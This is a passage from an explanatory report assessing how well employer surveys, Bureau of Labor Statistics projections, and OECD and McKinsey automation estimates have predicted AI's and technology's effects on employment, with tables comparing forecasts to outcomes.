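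After that, businesses predicted their own AI use better. At the start of 2025, around 9% planned to use AI within six months, and Allen found that actual use had reached that level by the end of June. More impressively, Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group think tank, noticed that the share of businesses expecting to use AI began to climb in August 2024, about six months before actual use sped up. A baseline that continued the past trend would have missed that acceleration.

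Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, compared businesses' expected and actual use of AI from 2023 to 2026 and found what they call a learning curve. Adoption was at first slower than businesses expected, then faster, and recently about as fast. In the third quarter of 2023, according to TechInformed, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, and it grew by 14%. On average, their forecasts were within 2 percentage points of actual use, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*. That is a large margin, because only 4% to 10% of businesses used AI for most of the period. Accuracy varied greatly between industries.

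The latest comparison of forecast and actual use is uncertain. TechInformed reports that over 20% of businesses in late 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and that just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. But the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts use at between 17% and 20% from December to early May, and Bonney, Breaux and colleagues' *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) puts it at about 18% in April. Either use rose quickly in May and June, or Highfill and Samuels calculated it differently, for example by leaving out businesses that answered "do not know". If use was 18%, the forecast was a little too high.

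Forecasts from mid-2025 are even harder to score, because in November the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about AI in any business function. Reported use jumped from about 10% to 17%. Figures differ even more between surveys. Allen compares the Census Bureau's 18% of firms using AI at the end of 2025 with an Atlanta Fed estimate that 78% of the labour force worked at firms using AI. Much of that gap exists because large firms use AI more and employ most people. A scorer therefore has to take the forecast and the outcome from the same survey.

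Many businesses also couldn't make a forecast. In the 2023–24 data, 14% of businesses weren't using AI and didn't know whether they would be using it in six months. If one in ten of them had started, use would have risen by 1.4 percentage points, more than the rise that businesses forecast.

The Census Bureau has asked about AI's effects on staff only occasionally. In the winter of 2023–24, businesses expected these effects to roughly double within six months, as the next table shows.

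| Effect of AI | Reported by AI users, past six months | Expected by firms planning to use AI, next six months |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in total employment | 2.6% | 6.1% |
| Rise in total employment | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| Training of existing staff | 20.8% | 41.9% |

The bureau asked again two winters later. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports in its abstract that AI-related falls in employment had by then occurred "in only 2% of firms". This could be a share of AI users, in which case the expected rise in job cuts had still not come after nearly two years. It could also be a share of all firms, which would equal about 11% of AI users and mean that cuts had become much more common. The first reading seems more likely, because the abstract calls such cuts rare and gives another figure for AI users just before this one. That reading would also agree with the New York results. Response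 rates were low, though, at about 16% in the first round and 10% in the second.

### Forecasts of sales and headcount

Employers are better at more familiar forecasts. *Surveying Business Uncertainty* (2019) tested the Atlanta Fed survey in which executives give five possible outcomes and a probability for each. The growth executives expected at their own firms strongly predicted actual growth a year later, and those who reported more uncertainty made larger errors. Davis, Foster and colleagues (2020) collected similar forecasts from 35,000 US manufacturing plants. The forecasts were in line with each plant's past growth, and they were less certain for plants with a more volatile history.

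The CFO Survey, which Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta, has a similar record for finance chiefs. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Internet Appendix to "Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce"*, compared year-ahead forecasts of revenue, prices, wages and unit costs with what the same companies later reported. The average forecasts and outcomes for 14 industries from 2022 to 2025 matched closely. Individual companies' errors can cancel out in an average, but errors they all share do not, and finance chiefs as a group missed the strong recovery in sales in 2021.

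A sudden improvement in AI would reach every employer at about the same time, so their forecasts would tend to be wrong in the same direction. A survey of 1,000 companies would then be little more accurate than a survey of 50.

Managers tend to be overconfident too. Economists who have compared American managers' forecasts with outcomes find that the forecasts aren't too optimistic on average, but their ranges are too narrow. The managers' uncertainty can still be informative. Suppose one manager expects to be within 2% of her forecast and another within 6%, and they miss by 4% and 12%. The second was right to be less certain, but both should have given ranges twice as wide.

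Managers also misjudge trends, though not always in the same direction. The American managers read too much into their latest results, while managers of German firms that had been growing or shrinking for some time forecast too little further change. A reader therefore can't apply the same correction to every employer's forecast.

### Three-year forecasts of AI's effect

The largest recent survey of executives relies on this good record. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia how AI had affected employment at their firms over the past three years and how it would affect it over the next three. More than 90% reported no effect so far, and the average effect was close to zero. Yet they expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, which Yotzov and colleagues convert to about 1.75 million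 jobs by 2028.

Yotzov and colleagues also show that executives' one-year forecasts of sales and headcount match outcomes well, and write that this increases their confidence in the AI forecasts. It should do so only slightly. Suppose a firm with 1,000 employees expects to have 1,020 in a year and ends up with 1,015. Its forecast is excellent, with an error of half a percent. But a 0.7% cut over three years is 7 people, or two or three a year, so the firm could be completely wrong about AI's effect on its staffing and still forecast its total headcount very well.

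The 0.7% is also approximate, because executives chose from five categories. Yotzov and colleagues counted any cut of more than 5% as 7.5% and any smaller cut as 2.5%. The 8% of firms that expected a large cut therefore lowered the average forecast by 0.6 points, more than the 18% that expected a small one. If the large cuts average 10%, the expected fall is closer to 0.9%.

In early 2025, British executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.8% over the next three years. By the following winter, they expected 1.4%. The two forecast periods overlap by more than two years, so most of the change is probably a real revision. It may well have been justified, since AI improved a lot in those months, but it suggests that the new figure is a poor guide to what the same executives will think next winter.

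American employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%, while American executives expected a fall of 1.2%. Executives know more about their firms' plans, which may involve few layoffs that employees would notice. Among British firms that expected cuts and were asked a follow-up question, about two-thirds of the reduction was to come from hiring fewer people.

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that finance chiefs in the CFO Survey also expect AI to reduce employment slightly in the near term. On average, they reported that AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025, but the revenue effects they reported imply a gain of only 0.6%. AI may have improved work in ways that hadn't yet increased sales. Or the executives may have been guessing, in which case even their reports of what AI has already done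 are an unreliable basis for scoring their forecasts.

### What this implies for five-year forecasts

Nobody has tested whether a head of human resources can predict her company's mix of jobs five years ahead, which is roughly what the World Economic Forum asks. The successful forecasts described above covered a year at most. They were about totals such as sales and headcount, or whether a business would use AI at all, and many came from chief executives and finance chiefs. The Forum asks about a longer period and a less familiar quantity, so its respondents' errors are probably much larger.

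The short-term surveys suggest that employers overestimate both the hiring and the layoffs that AI will cause, as New York's service firms did in 2024. The Forum's employers similarly overestimated how quickly machines would take over tasks. If this tendency carries over to the 2025 edition, the gross figures of 92 million jobs lost and 170 million created are more likely to be too high than the net figure, where some of the exaggeration cancels out. Dividing the job losses by three or by twelve would be rash, however, because those ratios come from two forecasts in one region.

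A forecast of layoffs within six months fails if the layoffs come a year late, though they would still fall within a five-year forecast. The New York surveys don't show whether firms predicted layoffs too early or were wrong altogether. The share of AI-using firms reporting layoffs rose from 1% to 4% in the latest year, and adoption exceeded expectations, so some of the predicted cuts may still be coming. The six-month record therefore gives more reason to doubt employers' timing than to doubt that AI will eventually eliminate jobs.

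The Forum could learn more before 2030 by also asking each company for a one-year forecast, then asking the same companies a year later what happened. A company that expects to lose a fifth of its clerks in five years should have some idea how many it will lose in the first.

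## How accurate have official employment projections been?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment from population, output and past trends, not from surveys of what employers expect. About ten years later, it usually publishes a comparison with actual employment. Its projections of the mix of occupations have consistently beaten a simple baseline, though often by a small margin. Its projections of total employment have often been far off, and it has badly underestimated how quickly some occupations would shrink.

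### From population to occupations

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections Methods Overview* sets out six steps.

1. Labour force. The Bureau divides the projected population into groups by age, sex, race and ethnicity. It multiplies the size of each group by the share that it expects to be working or looking for work.
2. The whole economy. A commercial model from S&P Global turns the labour force, together with assumptions about energy prices, taxes and interest rates, into GDP and total employment. The model always reaches full employment in the target year.
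3. Demand. The Bureau divides GDP among the goods and services that consumers, businesses, governments and foreigners will buy.
4. Output by industry. Tables of what industries buy from one another convert demand for cars, for example, into demand for steel and rubber as well.
5. Jobs by industry. A regression estimates the hours each industry needs from its output, its wages relative to its prices, and the passage of time, which picks up steady changes in productivity. The Bureau then converts hours into jobs.
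6. Jobs by occupation. A large table shows what share of each industry's staff works in each occupation. The Bureau adjusts these shares for the target year and multiplies them by the industry's projected employment.

The regression automatically extends past technical progress into the future. The Bureau applies judgement about new technology mainly when it adjusts the occupational shares. Its economists read research and news stories, interview experts, and decide whether an occupation's share of an industry's jobs will rise or fall.

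For example, ticket agents made up 13.9% of airline staff in 2019, according to Atalay's *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* (Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, 2020). Suppose an airline industry of 500,000 people grows by 10%. If the agents' share stays the same, their number also grows by 10%, from 69,500 to about 76,500. If the economists decide that booking websites will cut that share by a fifth, the number falls to about 61,000. That one judgement turns 10% growth into a 12% decline, but it doesn't change total US employment, which the earlier steps have already fixed.

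Official forecasters in Europe use a similar method. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, projects jobs by industry and then divides them among occupations, as did Britain's Working Futures series. ROA, a research centre at Maastricht University, does much the same for the Netherlands but projects only about six years ahead, which should be easier.

### The projections for 2014–24

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' newest *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, from April 2026, reports that total employment grew by 12.9% over 2014–24, about twice the projected 6.5%. On a base of about 150 million jobs, the projection was nearly 10 million jobs too low.

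The Bureau attributes this to recovery and expansion after the Great Recession of 2007–09 and after the pandemic. That can't be the whole explanation, because the projection already assumed full employment in 2024. Either more people were available for work than the Bureau expected, or unemployment fell below the level it treats as full employment, or more people held two jobs. Immigration probably played a part. In *Fewer Immigrants Means Fewer Workers, Less Growth*, the economist Dean Baker attributes 6.6 million of the decade's 19.2 million new jobs to immigrants, although the Bureau must have expected some of them. According to its *Projections Evaluations Homepage*, the Bureau didn't evaluate its labour force or macroeconomic projections for this decade, so there is no official breakdown of the error.

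The Bureau also reports that it correctly projected the direction of employment change for 86% of major occupational groups. That is only slightly better than predicting growth for every group, which would have scored 82% because 18 of the 22 groups grew.

The 86% also doesn't fit the Bureau's other figures. It would mean that the Bureau got 19 of the 22 groups right, but no combination of its projections and the outcomes gives 19. The Bureau projected that two groups would decline, and four did. If both of its projected declines happened, it got 20 groups right. If only one happened, it got 18 right. The Bureau therefore either tied with a forecast that every group would grow or beat it by two groups, unless it counted a nearly flat group in some special way.

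Its main test uses each occupation's share of all jobs rather than total growth. The baseline is no change in these shares. Each error in the table is the sum of the misses for every occupation or group, in percentage points.

| | Bureau's error | Baseline's error | Skill score | Bureau closer in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major groups | 9.6 | 11.5 | 0.17 | 13 of 22 |
| Detailed occupations | 19.6 | 21.1 | 0.07 | 475 of 820 |

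These sums count each misplaced job twice, once for the occupation with one job too many and once for the occupation with one too few. The Bureau's 19.6 points therefore mean that it put about 9.8% of jobs in the wrong occupation, or 16.7 million out of 170 million. The baseline, which assumed that nothing would change, put 17.9 million in the wrong occupation. Despite its research on hundreds of industries and occupations, the Bureau placed only about 1.2 million more jobs correctly than the baseline did.

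Office work, production, and healthcare practitioners account for nearly all of the Bureau's advantage for the major groups. Offices and factories had employed a shrinking share of Americans for years, so the Bureau could do well there without special insight into new technology. It did much worse on healthcare support. It expected that group's share of jobs to change by almost half a percentage point, but the share barely moved.

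### Earlier evaluations

Earlier editions of the evaluation cover 2002–12, 2004–14, 2006–16, 2008–18 and 2012–22. The Bureau of Labor Statistics skipped 2010–20 because of the pandemic, according to its *Methods of Projections Evaluation*. The skill scores below all use unchanged shares as the baseline.

| Decade | Projected growth | Actual growth | Direction right | Faster than average: right | Skill, major groups | Skill, detailed occupations |
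|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–12 | 14.8% | 0.9% | 84% | 57% | 0.40 | not given |
| 2004–14 | 13.0% | 3.4% | 82% | 58% | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| 2006–16 | 10.4% | 3.6% | 78% | 57% | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 2008–18 | 10.1% | 6.7% | 78% | 52% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 2012–22 | 10.8% | 13.2% | 77% | 67% | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 2014–24 | 6.5% | 12.9% | 86% | not given | 0.17 | 0.07 |

(The percentages for direction and for faster-than-average growth refer to detailed occupations up to 2008–18 and to major groups after that, which are easier to get right.)

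The Bureau's projection of total growth was too high four times and too low twice, with an average error of 7.1 percentage points. A forecast of no growth would have had an average error of 6.8 points. The Great Recession fell within the first four ten-year periods, and the Bureau can fairly say that it assumes full employment and doesn't try to predict recessions. But for anyone who reads the total as a forecast, the average error is about twice the 3.5% growth that the Bureau now projects for 2025–35.

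The Bureau's skill at projecting the mix of major groups seems to have fallen, from around 0.4 to around 0.15. Its errors grew, while the baseline's error was about the same at the end as at the start, so the mix of jobs hasn't become much more stable. Changes in how statisticians classify occupations may explain some of that growth, because they move people between categories in ways that no economist could have projected. The decades also overlap, so these are far from six independent tests.

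The Bureau advises readers to focus on the direction and relative size of changes rather than exact values. For 2008–18, though, it was right only 52% of the time about which occupations would grow faster than the whole economy, when a coin toss would have been right half the time. A student choosing between two careers would probably care more about which will grow faster than about whether both will grow.

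(It isn't clear how the Bureau calculates this percentage. The 67% for 2012–22 doesn't match any whole number out of 22 groups, so the Bureau may count only those that it projected to grow faster. In that case the fair comparison is the share of all groups that did so, and not a coin toss.)

### Could someone have done as well by extending past trends?

Comparing the Bureau's projections with a baseline of unchanged employment shares gives the Bureau credit for knowing that factory work has been declining for decades. A tougher test is whether its projections are more accurate than a continuation of past trends.

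Stekler and Thomas (2005), in *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000*, ran this test under contract to the Bureau. They compared its 1989 projections for 2000 with a baseline that repeated the growth of 1976–88. The table gives average percentage errors, weighted by employment.

| Projections for 2000 | Bureau's error | Past trend's error | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
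| 12 industry sectors | 7.4% | 7.2% | −0.03 |
| 174 detailed industries | 13.6% | 14.4% | 0.06 |
| 9 occupational groups | 5.3% | 11.8% | 0.55 |

The Bureau identified 12 of the 20 fastest-growing industries, about as many as the 13 identified by extrapolating the trend. It did far better than the trend for occupational groups. Among the 338 detailed occupations, it identified only six of the 20 that grew fastest. Stekler and Thomas couldn't calculate trends for these occupations because the definitions had changed.

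When Stekler and Thomas compared shares of employment, extending past trends worked well for industry sectors but did worse than assuming no change for occupational groups. The Bureau's skill score for industry sectors' shares is 0.38 against unchanged shares and −0.04 against the trend, so quoting only the first figure makes the projections look much better than they were.

One of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' most accurate projections was partly luck. Its projection of the labour force in 2000 was only 0.2 million too high, out of 141 million. But it had overestimated the share of people who would want to work, and the Census Bureau's underestimate of the population offset most of that error. With the correct population, the projection would have been 3.8 million too high.

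The Bureau of Labor Statistics now compares its industry projections with a straight-line extension of the previous ten years' trend. For total nonfarm wage and salary employment in 2014–24, its *Industry Projections Evaluation* reports an error of 6.0% for the Bureau's projection and 13.0% for the straight line, a skill score of 0.54. The baseline was unusually easy to beat because the ten years before 2014 included the Great Recession. In construction, the line extended the housing collapse and projected 3.5 million jobs in 2024, when the industry had 8.2 million.

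The Bureau did worse at predicting whether each sector would grow or shrink. It expected manufacturing, utilities, information and the federal government to shrink, and all four grew. It expected mining to grow slightly, and mining shrank. It was right about the other 11 sectors, but a forecast of growth in every sector would have been right about 15 of the 16.

The record over a longer period is better. In the four evaluations from 2002–12 to 2008–18, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had a smaller average error than its naive model in 12 of the 14 sectors for which its *Industry Projections* summary gives an average.

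Atalay also tested the occupational projections by grouping occupations into 100 categories and comparing each category's projected growth, as a share of the workforce, with its actual growth. The projections explained 25.6% of the variation for 2010–19 and 16.3% for 2000–10. This is useful to a planner, but it leaves most of the differences between categories unexplained.

The sizes of the changes the Bureau projected for that decade were about right on average. Where it projected that one category would grow 10 points faster than another, the actual gap was about 11 points. It did, however, greatly underestimate the changes in some occupations.

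Atalay also tested whether the Bureau's projections would have improved by including estimates of each occupation's probability of automation from the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the engineer Michael Osborne. Adding these estimates explained a further 8.3% of the variation. The true benefit is probably smaller, because Atalay chose the weights for the two sources after seeing the outcomes. But the result suggests that the Bureau gave too little weight to how easily machines could take over routine work.

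### Occupations that technology was supposed to replace

In 2010, the Bureau projected that the number of telemarketers would grow by 7% over the next decade, but it fell by almost half. The Bureau should have expected a decline, since the number had already dropped by more than a third between 1999 and 2009, and its own earlier projection for 2008–18 had been a fall of 11%.

Telemarketers are one of 27 occupations that the sociologist Michael Handel collected from well-known writing on robots and AI. *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation* (Handel, 2022) compares the Bureau's projections for 2008–18 with the outcomes. The table shows some of the results.

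| Occupation | Change 1999–2009 | Projected 2008–18 | Actual 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −37% | −11% | −51% |
| Computer programmers | −30% | −3% | −41% |
| Journalists | −20% | −6% | −28% |
| Ticket agents | −36% | +8% | −21% |
| Retail salespersons | +13% | +8% | +1% |
| Cashiers | +9% | +4% | +3% |
| Heavy truck drivers | −1% | +13% | +9% |
| Customer service representatives | +23% | +18% | +32% |
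| Labourers and stock movers | +5% | −1% | +28% |
| Interpreters and translators | +193% | +22% | +49% |
| *All occupations on the list* | +9% | +8% | +8% |

For the whole list, the Bureau was almost exactly right, because its errors cancelled out. For single occupations it missed by 14.7 percentage points on average, while "no change" would have missed by 16.2, for a skill score of about 0.09. Extending the trend of 1999–2009 would have come closer than the Bureau for 13 of the 26 occupations with figures, and the Bureau would have come closer for the other 13. (The trend figures come from a survey that leaves out the self-employed, so the comparison is approximate.)

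The Bureau greatly underestimated the decline of telemarketers, programmers and journalists. It also underestimated the growth of interpreters, customer service representatives and warehouse stock movers, so the errors about declining occupations don't by themselves show that it underestimates technology. Any cautious forecaster will seem to have predicted too little change in the occupations that turn out to have changed most.

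Factors other than automation were the main causes of the worst misses. The Bureau's researchers attribute the fall in telemarketing mostly to "do not call" registries and caller ID, and the decline they projected for programmers after 2019 mostly to work moving abroad. For shop workers, Handel considers online shopping more important than robots or AI. Retail also lagged the rest of the economy after 2014. The Bureau projected 0.6 million too many retail jobs for 2024, but far too few jobs overall.

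Handel concluded that there was little sign of job losses speeding up because of AI. His data on outcomes stop in 2019, before ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence about today's AI. But he also listed the Bureau's projections for 2019–29, which can be checked at the halfway point against its count for 2024. The Bureau expected the number of interpreters and translators to grow from 77,400 to 92,900 by 2029, but by 2024 it had slipped to 75,300. The Bureau also expected customer service representatives to lose 59,000 jobs in ten years, and they lost about 205,000 in five. The number of paralegals, another occupation people often expect AI to replace, had already passed the projection for 2029.

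The Bureau's favourite example is photographic process workers, who developed film. Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025), in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, describe how the Bureau saw that digital cameras would replace film and adjusted its model before the decline showed up in employment data. It projected that employment would fall 23.6% between 2004 and 2014. Employment actually fell 67%, from 86,300 to 28,800. The adjustment was in the right direction and clearly better than none, but the projected fall was only about a third of the actual one, even though the Bureau thought the technology's path was clear.

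The Bureau's caution worked better for truck drivers. In the 2010s many people expected self-driving trucks to replace them, but the Bureau decided that regulation and safety concerns would slow the technology, and made no adjustment for it. The number of heavy truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023.

New occupations cause the opposite problem. Atalay found that the Bureau underestimated growth in mathematical science jobs during the 2010s, when companies began hiring many data scientists. The Bureau now expects the number of data scientist jobs to grow 34.6% by 2035, among the fastest rates of any occupation. Data scientists have had their own category in the official classification only since 2018, so no ten-year projection for them has reached its target year.

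### How the Bureau treats AI

Machovec and colleagues write that the Bureau of Labor Statistics handles AI like any other technology and generally adjusts its models only when research gives a clear idea of the effect on jobs. Bureau staff used published AI exposure scores to choose which occupations to research, according to the Bureau's *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*.

The case studies show how the economists weigh technology's effects on jobs. Insurance companies can use drones to photograph a damaged roof and AI to estimate the payout, so the Bureau projected that employment of claims adjusters would fall by 4.4% between 2023 and 2033. AI helps software developers write code, but demand for software should rise as it gets cheaper, and companies need people to build AI systems. The Bureau therefore projected 17.9% growth for developers. It projected 17.1% growth for financial advisers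 despite competition from automated advice, because older people have more savings and are less likely to trust an app.

These arguments are reasonable, but the projected numbers depend on how much AI raises productivity and how much demand grows in response, and the Bureau had no data that could settle which effect would be larger. If AI doubles what a developer can produce, the number of developers stays the same only if customers want twice as much software. If demand grew somewhat less than that, employment would fall instead of growing as projected.

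The Bureau has since published two more sets of projections. The figures for 2024–34 come from its *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026), and those for 2025–35 from its August 2026 release. The two periods share nine years, so if the projections differ greatly, the Bureau has probably changed its view.

| | 2024–34 | 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|
| All occupations | +3.1% | +3.5% |
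| Computer and mathematical | +10.1% | +7.3% |
| Data scientists | +33.5% | +34.6% |
| Sales | −2.0% | −1.4% |
| Office and administrative | −3.9% | −4.0% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics made its main change to computer jobs, cutting their projected growth by more than a quarter even as it raised the total. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* lists these jobs among the groups where the Bureau concentrated its adjustments for AI, along with the arts, law and business administration, but doesn't say how much of the cut is due to AI. The outlook for office work hardly changed, and even the steepest declines projected for it aren't due only to AI. For instance, the Bureau expects the number of typists to fall by 34% by 2035, partly because other workers now do their own typing, as TechInformed notes.

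### An early check on 18 exposed occupations

Readers can check whether the Bureau is too cautious about AI without waiting until 2034, by looking at the 18 occupations it flagged in November 2024 as exposed to AI. The list in Gizmodo's *American Jobs with AI Exposure Really Are Starting to Disappear, Data Show* includes customer service representatives, graphic designers, translators, paralegals and several kinds of secretary and sales representative.

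The Bureau's published table of projections for 2024–34 includes all of the same occupations except models, who are very few. It implies that combined employment in these exposed occupations will fall by about 0.9% over the decade, while employment in all occupations grows by 3.1%. That is a gap of about 0.4 points a year. In the year to May 2025 the gap was 1 point, with employment in the exposed occupations falling by 0.2% and total employment growing by 0.8%.

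Healthcare is growing so fast that including medical secretaries hides part of the decline. Without them, employment in the group fell by 1.6% in a year, according to Bloomberg Tax, and by the same amount the year before. The Bureau's projections for these occupations, also without medical secretaries, add up to a fall of 1.3% over ten years, which is less than they lost in either year.

Customer service representatives account for most of this. Their number fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025. The Bureau had projected a loss of 153,700 over the whole decade. Its newest projection is a slightly smaller loss of 141,800 between 2025 and 2035, but most of the earlier projected loss had probably already happened by 2025. The Bureau therefore seems to have lowered its expectations for the 2030s, although the percentages don't show it.

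One year is a short test, and AI may not be the cause. Companies have also moved customer service work abroad, and office jobs were shrinking long before ChatGPT. The annual count blends three years of surveys, so it is a poor guide to timing, and the Bureau doesn't claim that jobs will disappear at an even pace over the ten years. Still, if these occupations shrink by about 1.6% a year until 2034, they will lose about 15% of their jobs, more than ten times the projected share. That would be the same kind of mistake the Bureau made with film developers, when it predicted a decline but expected it to be much slower than it was.

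## How have the OECD's and McKinsey's estimates of automatable work held up?

The OECD's and McKinsey's estimates of automatable work have changed a lot, the OECD's mainly because its researchers changed their methods. Jobs rated high-risk have grown more slowly than others, but an older, simpler way of sorting jobs predicted the slower growth at least as well. The early estimates were least accurate for creative and intellectual work, which they rated as safe.

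### Where the 47% came from

Most of these estimates respond to Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), an Oxford paper that put 47% of US jobs at high risk of automation. Frey and Osborne started with O*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks and skills of each occupation. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they chose 70 occupations they felt sure about and asked whether existing equipment could do every task in the job, given enough data. They labelled 37 automatable and 33 not.

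They then extended these labels to 632 other occupations. They argued that handling objects in cluttered places, creative work and dealing with people would be hard to automate, and chose nine O*NET ratings to measure these, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to give each occupation a probability of being automatable, based on how its nine ratings compared with those of the 70 labelled occupations. Telemarketers got 99% and recreational therapists 0.3%. Frey and Osborne counted every job in an occupation that scored above 70% as high risk.

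To check the classifier, they trained it on half of the labels and tested it on the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked the first higher about 89% of the time. The nine ratings therefore predicted the labels well, but the test couldn't detect errors in the labels themselves. If the experts had misjudged cashiers, for example, the classifier would have learned their mistake.

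The final scores contradict some of the labels. The experts were confident that machines couldn't replace waiters, but the classifier gave waiters 94%, so they count towards the 47%. It gave surveyors 38%, although the experts had labelled them automatable.

Some of the labels look doubtful too. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, point out that the experts called accountants and auditors fully automatable, though their listed tasks include interviewing workers and conferring with company officials. The headline figure also depends on the cut-off for high risk. Coelli and Borland calculate that 64% of jobs would be at high risk with a cut-off of 50%, and 31% with one of 90%.

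Frey and Osborne wrote that the high-risk jobs could be automated over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They kept the date vague because predictions about technology have a poor record, citing the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 claim that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. The pace would also depend on wages, the price of machines, regulation and public acceptance, which they had not modelled.

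Even so, they treated the probabilities as a rough timeline. Few jobs had middling scores, so they predicted a wave of automation, then a plateau, then a second wave. Coelli and Borland think the gap probably comes from combining nearly evenly split labels with a statistical method that pushes scores towards 0 or 100%. If so, the gap is no reason to expect a plateau.

### From 47% to 9%, then 14%

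In 2016 the OECD published a much lower estimate, which it had commissioned from three economists in Germany. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) put 9% of jobs at high risk, both in the US and on average across 21 countries. The economists objected that people in the same occupation do different work. For instance, Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a score of 98%, but only 24% of these clerks do their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact.

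Arntz and colleagues used the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which asks individual workers what they do in their jobs. They estimated how Frey and Osborne's scores varied with American workers' tasks, education and other characteristics, used the result to calculate a score for each worker, and counted the workers who scored at least 70%. Their estimate therefore relies on Frey and Osborne's judgement of what machines can do and isn't an independent check of it.

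Arntz and colleagues explain the drop from 47% to 9% by differences between workers in the same occupation. Later researchers doubt this. The survey data sorted American workers into only about 40 broad groups, and Coelli and Borland think most of the drop came from blurring the differences between occupations within each group.

Suppose a group contains 100 workers in an occupation that scores 95% and 100 in one that scores 35%, so half are at high risk. If the survey data don't distinguish the two occupations, the best estimate for every worker is 65%, which is below the cut-off. The share at high risk falls from 50% to zero, though neither the average score nor anyone's work has changed. In practice, workers' answers about their tasks would distinguish some of them, so the effect would be smaller.

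Stephany and Lorenz (2021), in *The Future of Employment Revisited*, give a related explanation. They asked 35 experts whether machines would take over much of the work in Austria's 100 most common occupations. When they reduced the answers to a yes or a no for each occupation, as Frey and Osborne had, the model produced many very high and very low scores. When they used the share of experts who said yes, most scores fell near the middle and few workers were at high risk. The ranking of broad occupational groups hardly changed.

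That is good evidence that the statistical model can change the headline figure even when opinions about technology stay the same. The test is imperfect because the yes-or-no version used only the occupations on which at least three-quarters of the experts agreed, which left out the doubtful cases.

Two years after the 9% estimate, the OECD raised its average. In *Automation, skills use and training*, Nedelkoska and Quintini returned to Frey and Osborne's expert labels and used more detailed occupational codes. Quintini explained in a 2019 presentation of the same name that the Canadian part of the survey made this possible. Nedelkoska and Quintini put 14% of jobs in 32 countries, or over 66 million, at high risk, according to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018). The OECD economist Hyee gives their US figure as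 10%.

| Estimate | US jobs at high risk | Average across countries | What received a score | Where the judgement about machines came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | 47% | not estimated | 702 occupations | Labels for 70 occupations |
| Arntz and colleagues, 2016 | 9% | 9% (21 countries) | Individual workers | Frey and Osborne's scores |
| Nedelkoska and Quintini, 2018 | 10% | 14% (32 countries) | Individual workers | Frey and Osborne's labels |

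Both studies relied on opinions from 2013, so the rise from 9% to 14% doesn't mean that machines had improved. The US estimate rose by only one point, so the increase came mainly from other countries. No country was above 12% in the 2016 study, but Slovakia reached 34.6% in the 2018 study. The 2018 study also complicates Stephany and Lorenz's explanation of the gap. It started from yes-or-no labels and still put only a tenth of US jobs at high risk, so the form of the labels can't be the whole reason.

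The OECD has since replaced the Oxford labels. *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate* asked AI experts about roughly 100 skills and abilities, then used O*NET to work out which occupations rely on them. The OECD's *Employment Outlook* for 2023 put about 27% of employment in the occupations at highest risk. In the same edition, Green wrote that AI "may unsettle the established narrative" about automation and job losses. The 27% reflects newer opinions about AI but also a different definition of risk, so the increase from 14% in 2018 doesn't show that the risk has nearly doubled. Broecke, also writing for the OECD, still uses the 14% and adds that another third of jobs could change significantly.

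### McKinsey's moving date

Frey and Osborne cite McKinsey's 2013 estimate that algorithms could replace about 140 million knowledge workers worldwide. In *A Future That Works* (2017), McKinsey instead counted activities, such as collecting data or operating a machine. It estimated that existing technology could automate about half of the activities people are paid to do, but fewer than 5% of occupations completely.

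McKinsey also gave dates, which the OECD had avoided. In 2017 it expected that half of current work activities could be automated by 2055, give or take 20 years. In *The Economic Potential of Generative AI* (2023), it moved the midpoint to 2045 and the range to 2030–2060. It also raised the share of working time that existing technology could automate from about half to between 60% and 70%, mainly because AI had become much better at understanding language.

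McKinsey's midpoint was 38 years away in 2017 and 22 years away in 2023, so the expected wait shrank by 16 years in six years. That is a large revision, but one revision can't show whether McKinsey reacts too slowly to news. McKinsey could also argue that its 2017 range hasn't been proven wrong, since most of the new range lies inside it.

Over almost the same years, employers surveyed by the World Economic Forum revised their expectations in the opposite direction from McKinsey. Both revisions may have been right, because the employers were reporting how much their companies used machines, while McKinsey was reacting mainly to what a new kind of software could do.

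McKinsey's best-known figures for displaced workers come from *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* (2017). In its scenarios, automation displaces between almost none and about a third of the world's work by 2030, with a midpoint of 15%. The midpoint corresponds to about 400 million workers and the fastest scenario to 800 million. An outcome outside the scenarios' range is hard to imagine, and nobody can check the midpoint because it is a displacement figure.

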